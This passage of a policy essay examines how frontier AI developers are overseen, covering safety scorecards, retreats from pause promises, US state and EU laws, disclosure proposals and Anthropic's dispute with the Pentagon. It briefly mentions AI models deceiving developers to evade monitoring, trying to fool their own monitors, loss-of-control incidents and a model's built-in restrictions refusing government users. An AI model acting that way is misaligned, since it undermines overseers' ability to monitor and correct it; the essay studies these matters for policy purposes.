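Scores for written promises also don't measure whether companies keep them. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A company with careful habits but a vague framework would score too low. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scores can be too high or too low, but they can't tell which companies' scores are wrong without someone checking inside the companies.

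### Two broader scorecards

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more than their written frameworks. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
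|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

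"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks such as losing control of future AI systems, and every company did badly at it.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that it has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. It grades companies partly on whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe, and on whether they answered the institute's own survey, which four of the nine did not. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and inspect their models. These objections might change some grades, but they are unlikely to raise a D to an A.

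A more serious limit is that the experts relied mostly on public information and had to assume that what companies told them was true. They based Anthropic's B for governance on its published structure and policies and its known record, and could not inspect its internal decisions. They also graded it before the October filing revealed how the founders would keep control.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only how much 13 companies disclosed about their models. Its 100 indicators cover topics from training data and computing power to rules for users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank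 but gain little from a high one.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which used new indicators and covered new companies. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that did not prepare a report. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

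There are some hints that companies are more open about their rules for users than about their own governance, though the overall averages combine too many subjects to show whether this is so. In the 2024 edition, several companies explained for the first time how they enforced their usage policies. In 2025, American companies scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release, including usage policies. The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI for its regular reports on malicious users, and in the same table urged it to stop its leaders from overruling its safety advisers.

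Companies publish their rules for users in full but disclose only limited information about how they enforce them. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about how people used their models and what effects this had. Anthropic publishes ban figures, but without reasons for the bans or the number of active users. When rules apply to the companies' own leaders, outsiders often can't read even the rules.

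### Promises to pause

The most important promises in the early frameworks were to stop development. Anthropic had promised to halt development of a model that was too dangerous for its safeguards, even if competitors got ahead as a result. It removed that commitment in February 2026 and now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The *AI Safety Index* concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

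A respectable argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the same models a little later, and the careful company will have less influence over how that goes. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing companies supports part of this argument, because each company's restraint in the model can depend on what it expects of the other. Anthropic also explained its reasoning at length, whereas xAI rewrote its framework in 2025 and changed "would" to "may" in several places without clearly explaining why.

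Even so, a promise to stop regardless of competitors was valuable because it would hold when stopping was expensive. Anthropic gave up the promise as competition intensified and its models became more capable. The company may have been right to do so, but it had a large financial interest in the decision, and nobody outside could veto it. Under its earlier framework, Anthropic's board had to approve revisions, and the company had to consult the trust.

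A company's promise is also weaker if it depends on what other companies do. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All of them wanted competitors in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as confirming that the company will not slow down alone.

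Companies sometimes keep a promise that hurts their business. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by naming Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Few companies would have accepted that consequence, and the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about more than revenue. But the promise was a form of user oversight. It restricted what an exceptionally powerful customer could do and placed no limits on Anthropic's own leaders.

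### Unflattering reports

Companies also publish facts that make them look bad. Anthropic discovered and disclosed that it had mistakenly left some filters off for its contractors. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was criticized for this, while the other companies in the institute's index avoided the criticism because they did not disclose how their outside tests related to internal use.

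A company that cared only about its image would have kept such facts quiet, and outsiders would probably have had trouble discovering them.

These reports are compatible with the weaker pause promises. A company may sincerely want to be honest about its mistakes and still refuse to slow down, because admitting a mistake is somewhat embarrassing but pausing could lose it the lead. The reports are therefore some reason to believe what companies publish about technical failures, but little evidence of how leaders would behave when more was at stake.

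They also concern faulty settings and late tests, not misconduct by executives. Leaders lose no power by admitting that a filter was off. Admitting that a founder had used an unreleased model against a politician could end careers and lead to prosecution, and the founder might help decide whether to publish the admission. If no such report ever appears, it could be because no misconduct happened, nobody noticed it, or someone decided not to disclose it.

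## The view that the law must require it

METR can examine a company's internal models only with the company's permission, and a company can rewrite its own promises. A law applies whether or not the company agrees. It also applies to competitors, so a company that has to report its accidents is at less of a disadvantage than one that reports them voluntarily.

Supporters of legislation add that governments know too little about AI to make good decisions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that legislators may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to check it. The Office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026) points out in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards,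 Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports.

A law changes a company's incentives only if breaking it costs enough. In the earlier invented example, developer oversight would cost the company $40 million and save it $20 million, so it would comply only if it expected refusal to cost more than the $20 million difference. If the government caught one refusal in ten, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the maximum fine in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

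Small fines can still work, because a violation also brings bad publicity and most large companies would rather not break the law openly. Kwon and Casper list stronger penalties, including fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. Personal liability may be the most useful against insider misuse, since the executives who gain from secrecy would face the penalty themselves.

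### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach". It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of that risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

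New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version copies much of California's wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main differences, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident and that large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also name their main owners and renew the registration every two years. The office can add reporting rules.

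The original RAISE bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, does require an annual independent audit of whether a large developer is complying with the law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
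|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Regularly |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
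| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors can do the audits needed to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire them.

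SB 53 also protects employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on the investigation, which is more than most companies promise in their published policies. Illinois has similar rules and lets employees use a hotline that the attorney general runs.

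Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because an insider may be the only person able to reveal a violation. But California's rule covers only people who work on safety. An engineer who maintains servers or an assistant who schedules an executive's meetings is more likely to come across a secret political project, and would probably have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### An executive's campaign under the state laws

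The three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. In New York's text (New York State Senate, 2026), it is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

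An executive's covert election campaign doesn't fit this definition, because it kills nobody, destroys no property, and has a human directing it. The company wouldn't have to mention it in a quarterly summary or report it as an incident. The laws would cover an executive who used an internal model to make a biological weapon, so they do apply to some insider misuse, but only the most violent kind.

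The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. In New York, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best unreleased model, the company might not have to report it under this law. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

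Under this wording, Bauer-Kahan's office finds it unclear whether any incident in the past year met California's threshold for a report, even the attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. After eleven months of SB 53, there is little evidence of how strictly California will enforce it, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

### The European Union

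The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Its Code of Practice, published a few weeks earlier, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026.

Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers internal deployment. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use". The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but they think a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model can't claim this exemption, because it is developing a product.

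The Act's rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model "on the market", which complicates applying them to internal deployment. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company usually has to connect a model to tools and internal data before staff can do much with it, so most internal deployment would qualify. Nobody had tested this reading when Kwon and Casper published it in January 2026.

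The Code requires companies to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, even if they never release the model. They must also write a detailed report on each model they place on the market, including test results and how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

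When a company uses a model only internally, European regulators mostly get just the company's general safety framework. They may therefore learn much less about how the company uses these models than about how it uses the ones it sells. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company would presumably have to give regulators a detailed report on these models too.

### Three gaps

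Kwon and Casper argue that American and European rules share three weaknesses: it is unclear when they apply to internal use, they rely on fixed checks of systems that keep changing, and regulators lack the information to verify what companies tell them.

California and New York expect a large developer to review its safety assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Suppose twenty researchers try out a new model for a week. The next month, two hundred engineers use it to write code, and by the summer it is preparing the training data for its successor. The company could plausibly say extensive use began at any of these points, or call the whole period research.

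Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to decide when the law applies. It could apply when a model does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This test captures what makes internal use risky, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of that use. Alternatively, the duties could start once the company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier to verify but might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A legislature could combine the two tests, so that the computing limit would still cover a company that described all its internal use as research.

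A computing threshold also has to change as training becomes more efficient, because companies could learn to train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

**Fixed checks.** Companies change the models they sell at fairly distinct moments, because customers want stable versions. An internal model may change every day as the company trains it on its own code, gives it new tools or makes specialised copies. The state laws let each company decide when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code requires companies to update their reports after material changes, but also leaves much of that judgement to them.

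Suppose a company decides to reassess a model whenever a single change improves its score on some test by at least 5%. Forty changes of 1% each would improve the score by almost half without triggering a reassessment. The company could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it assessed, but the laws don't require it to. In the US, the quarterly summary would eventually reveal something, although by then the model the company assessed might no longer exist.

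The summaries that California and New York require don't have to include test results, methods or records of minor incidents, and neither state has a way to check whether a summary matches what is happening inside the company. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it arrives, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing a drug on people.

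Companies take a legal risk if they lie, because New York and Illinois prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But a vague summary is much safer for the company than a false one, and the regulator may learn just as little from it.

### The circular problem

The lack of information can also stop a regulator from using powers it already has. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI.

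A company might train a model large enough to fall under the bill but use it only in its own offices. The department may demand documents from the company if the bill covers it, but that depends on how much computing power went into the model, and the records that show this are among the documents the department would need to demand. Because there is no product, customer or complaint, the department has no obvious reason to ask, and the company could go on like this for years.

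The bill's main penalty bans a developer that hasn't cooperated from deploying its model. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban gives a company that keeps its model to itself no reason to cooperate.

New York's registration rule partly solves the problem, because large developers must identify themselves. But the form covers names, addresses and owners, not the models a company is using. The state could know that Anthropic was a frontier developer without knowing that it had an unreleased system like Model 2.

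The circle is probably less of a problem for finding companies than it sounds. Very few can afford to train frontier models, their data centres are hard to hide, and officials already know about companies like OpenAI without a register. Finding the models is much harder. A regulator can't ask for the test results of a system it doesn't know about, so a law would work better if it made companies list their most capable internal models and update the list when they add one.

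### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up a list of questions that regulators could use. They sort the questions into four categories and consider why companies might object to answering them.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Likely objection | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How an internal model differs from those on sale; its scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing power it uses | Competitors could learn about strategy and new models | Tell regulators first and the public later, or publish only relative figures |
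| Usage | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Competitors could copy working methods, and the public might be alarmed | Publish a general summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade the monitors | Publish training methods but keep details of the monitors confidential |
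| Governance | Which uses the company bans; the rules for staff; who has access | Weak internal processes would look bad | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company starts using its models in a significantly different way. This would avoid the common practice of reporting only when a new product comes out, which can miss internal work unrelated to that product.

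Charnock and colleagues pick out four priorities for companies unwilling to answer every question. A company should explain which worrying behaviours it watches for, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the work on its training process a human expert reviews. These priorities are sensible if the main danger is a model that acts against its developer's wishes. They help less against insider misuse, because they leave out the questions about banned uses and who has access.

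### Trade secrets and security

Companies have real secrets to protect. If a developer publicly disclosed that it was suddenly devoting far more computing power to internal research, its competitors might infer that it had made a breakthrough and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues would have developers share such figures only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

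Secrecy can also encourage racing, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid giving competitors a reason to panic, but they don't reassure competitors either, unless the regulator can publicly indicate whether everyone is following the rules.

California and New York already allow for trade secrets. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, as Public.Law reproduces it, lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's rule is almost identical. Embarrassment is not a permitted reason, which matters because a company could easily describe an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. But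 the company first decides what to redact, and somebody has to suspect a bad redaction before asking to see the original.

Sending secrets to a government creates a security risk, because a state office with details of every frontier developer's monitoring would attract hackers. New York exempts the reports from its public records law and tells the office to limit access to authorised staff. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators have found ways to handle confidential information. The problem therefore seems manageable, but AI regulators would need secure facilities and staff who understand the reports.

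The objection about reputation is harder to answer. Confidentiality can keep a bad practice out of the newspapers, but the regulator still sees it. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies gain from finding such problems early, and that they have only weak incentives to mislead because their reports leave a written record that others can later use against them.

This seems too optimistic. A record is useful against a company only if someone later discovers the truth, which is least likely during internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and want stronger outside oversight for this reason. Compulsory disclosure could also make companies look less closely at themselves, because an executive who has to report every problem the company finds has a reason not to look for problems.

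### Pending proposals

Several proposals from late 2026 would give outsiders more access or let them intervene. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders could see | What they could stop |
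|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Not law | Results of evaluations | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Not law | Results of evaluations | Release of an advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Work inside the company, through government evaluators | Dangerous models and overly fast growth in capabilities |
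| ASSURE Act (California) | Introduced on December 7 | Work inside the company, through evaluators the state assigns | Training, in an emergency |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | In negotiation with the House | Independent tests of models every four months | It is mainly a testing requirement |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | Proposal by an advocacy group | How companies use AI to develop new models | It is mainly a disclosure requirement |

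A rule about release, like the MONITOR Act's, does little about a model that a company never intends to release. The SAFE AI Act goes further because its evaluators would work inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. That liability wouldn't cover an executive's campaign, because the harm would be intended, but an evaluator inside the company might catch it.

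The ASSURE Act would fill several gaps in SB 53. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before release. They would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the Act would expand the definition of an incident to include the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. Those orders could halt a model's training, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

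The bill also changes which companies count as large. Under SB 53, this depends on revenue, so a company that kept a powerful model to itself and sold very little could escape the strictest rules. The ASSURE Act would count companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This is a much better test for internal deployment, because a company has to spend money to build a model even if it never sells it.

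State officials would assign the evaluators under the ASSURE Act. In Illinois, a developer hires its own auditor, subject to rules on competence and conflicts of interest. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests this difference could matter a great deal. Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't cover who would pay the evaluators.

The Massachusetts provision could be the first of these to pass or fail. The state Senate approved it early on July 24 as part of a $575 million economic development package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The House version contains nothing on frontier AI. Negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30, and the bill will fail if they don't finish by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*,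 2026).

Anthropic supports the provision, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which cited The Information. OpenAI told the negotiators to copy Illinois, where an auditor checks once a year whether a company has complied with the law. The Massachusetts evaluators would test the models themselves three times a year. OpenAI's preference for the lighter requirement fits the incentive argument, but Anthropic's support for the stricter one is some evidence against it, or at least a sign that companies differ in how much they mind being tested.

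Americans for Responsible Innovation published its framework in October. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at how AI helps to develop new models. DiMolfetta also reported that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was then working out the government's relationship with AI companies. The framework is narrower than Charnock and colleagues' list. It would help officials see how quickly AI was speeding up research, but probably not what executives were doing with the same models in politics.

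### Cost, speed and state capacity

Industry groups object to both what the laws require and how many there are. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditor laws because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. Carson (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the industry group TechNet objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

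TechNet has a point, because evaluators themselves disagree about whether the science is ready. The objection is weaker when auditors check whether a company did what it promised. They don't need a settled theory of AI risk to find out whether it ran the tests in its own framework.

The complaint about conflicting state rules is also weaker than it was. Illinois and New York took most of their definitions from California, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work. All three states can accept an equivalent federal standard in place of some of their own requirements, although Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as strict as its own. Legislators told Carson's news service that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, which would make it hard for a large developer to avoid them.

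Nobody has published a good estimate of what reporting on internal models would cost. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them. After that, it could reuse test results and the summaries it already prepares for California. Continuous inspection would cost both the company and the government more.

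The law's slowness is a more serious problem. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, California's register of auditors may not exist until 2029, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. METR expected the risk of rogue AI agents inside companies to grow within months. Even after the laws take effect, annual checks may be too infrequent. A model could spend six months in internal use, as GPT-4 did, between two Illinois audits. With the four-month interval in Massachusetts, at least one check would fall within those six months.

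The states may also lack people who can use the information they collect. Illinois's emergency management agency will administer the law there, and California's summaries go to its emergency office. These agencies know how to respond to disasters but have little experience judging whether a test of an AI model was any good. New York will charge large developers to fund its new office, which gives the office a more reliable budget. Expertise would also give a regulator more power for politicians to abuse, but a regulator that can't understand the reports offers little protection against the companies.

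Money may not be enough, because governments compete for staff with the companies they regulate. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI, which this competition could make difficult. One of their report's writers has since joined California's emergency office, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

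## The view that government overseers are a danger too

A regulator that can stop a company from training a model can also threaten to stop it for political reasons. Some critics therefore fear that state oversight would replace one unchecked power with another, and perhaps a more dangerous one, because governments also have police, prosecutors and armies. A company also can't move to another government's jurisdiction as easily as a customer can switch from OpenAI to Google.

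Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they are important customers of the companies they would oversee. An official who wants to use a model in a way the company forbids has a reason to use any power over the company to make it allow that use. Hurwicz's question about who guards the guardians applies to this official as much as to a chief executive.

Critics of state oversight have three worries. Officials might use their powers to punish a company that has annoyed them. They might get privileged access to strong models and use it for their own ends. The regulator might also start to serve the companies it regulates, or the politicians above it, instead of the public, a problem known as regulatory capture.

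### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence for the worry about punishment is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. At the time, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

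That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data on Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

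On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over its decisions. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would name it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

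Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the changeover. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, who complained of, among other things, Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here."

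### Two conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because one of the laws sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
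| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it objected to a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its main security argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

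The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) put more weight on what Claude might refuse to do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority thought the law concerned "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just by enforcing limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association,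 agrees with her, but it also backed Anthropic in court.

The different wording of the two laws explains some of the conflict, but not why one court saw retaliation and the other an ordinary contract dispute. On that point, the California ruling is more convincing, because a customer who merely dislikes a contract term has no need to forbid thousands of other companies from dealing with the supplier. The facts Lin set out also make the two incidents look less serious. One refusal happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The disagreement over the military operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

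The appeals ruling still stood in early December, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts and out of subcontracts for its work. The California court's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the broader measures. Gellis and Masnick, in *supply chain risk*, describe the injunction as all the relief the company had asked for. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the September decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. While the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably grant it.

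### A company's influence over its models

The dispute supports both sides of the argument about state oversight. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a company's influence over its own model can threaten a customer's security, and supporters of developer oversight make much the same point. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon at least tests each Claude model before using it, which few other customers could do as thoroughly.

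Hegseth's complaint about a veto also has some merit. Voters can remove a president who fights wars badly, but not Amodei. If every supplier could decide which military operations were acceptable, a few executives would have a large say in national defence.

But Anthropic's limits had restrained the government too. They prohibited mass surveillance that the company feared existing law might allow, and the people subject to such surveillance had no part in the negotiations. If a regulator could have ordered Anthropic to remove the limits, or quietly threatened its next model, the company might have given in before the public heard about the disagreement.

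The limits were still a weak check, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and couldn't technically block a prohibited use. The Pentagon could also buy from a competitor with fewer objections. Companies can slow a government this way for a while, but citizens would be unwise to rely on them.

### Privileged access

While the government was defending the designation in court, parts of it wanted Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. By the spring, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the California court. Anthropic offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, which is a good reason to let a government use a strong model early. But the case shows that even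 without an oversight law, officials can get such a model before most of the public does.

An oversight law would give government officials another way to get access to AI models. Evaluators often need a helpful-only version of a model. If they ask it to break into a bank's network and it succeeds, they learn that the model is dangerous and also how to break into the bank. An official could pass the method to an intelligence agency, or use the same access to search for damaging material on a political opponent. Either would be insider misuse within the government, and outsiders would find it as hard to detect as insider misuse at a company.

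A government could also do more with the model than most companies could, because it has tax records, police files and the legal power to demand other people's data. At the extreme, a head of state could use AI to seize power, but much smaller abuses would also make privileged access a problem.

### The federal evaluation centre

The main US body for testing frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials were informally reporting to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

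An earlier report also supports this. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a story in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

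CAISI was already in a poor position to resist political pressure. It hired a director in April, and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

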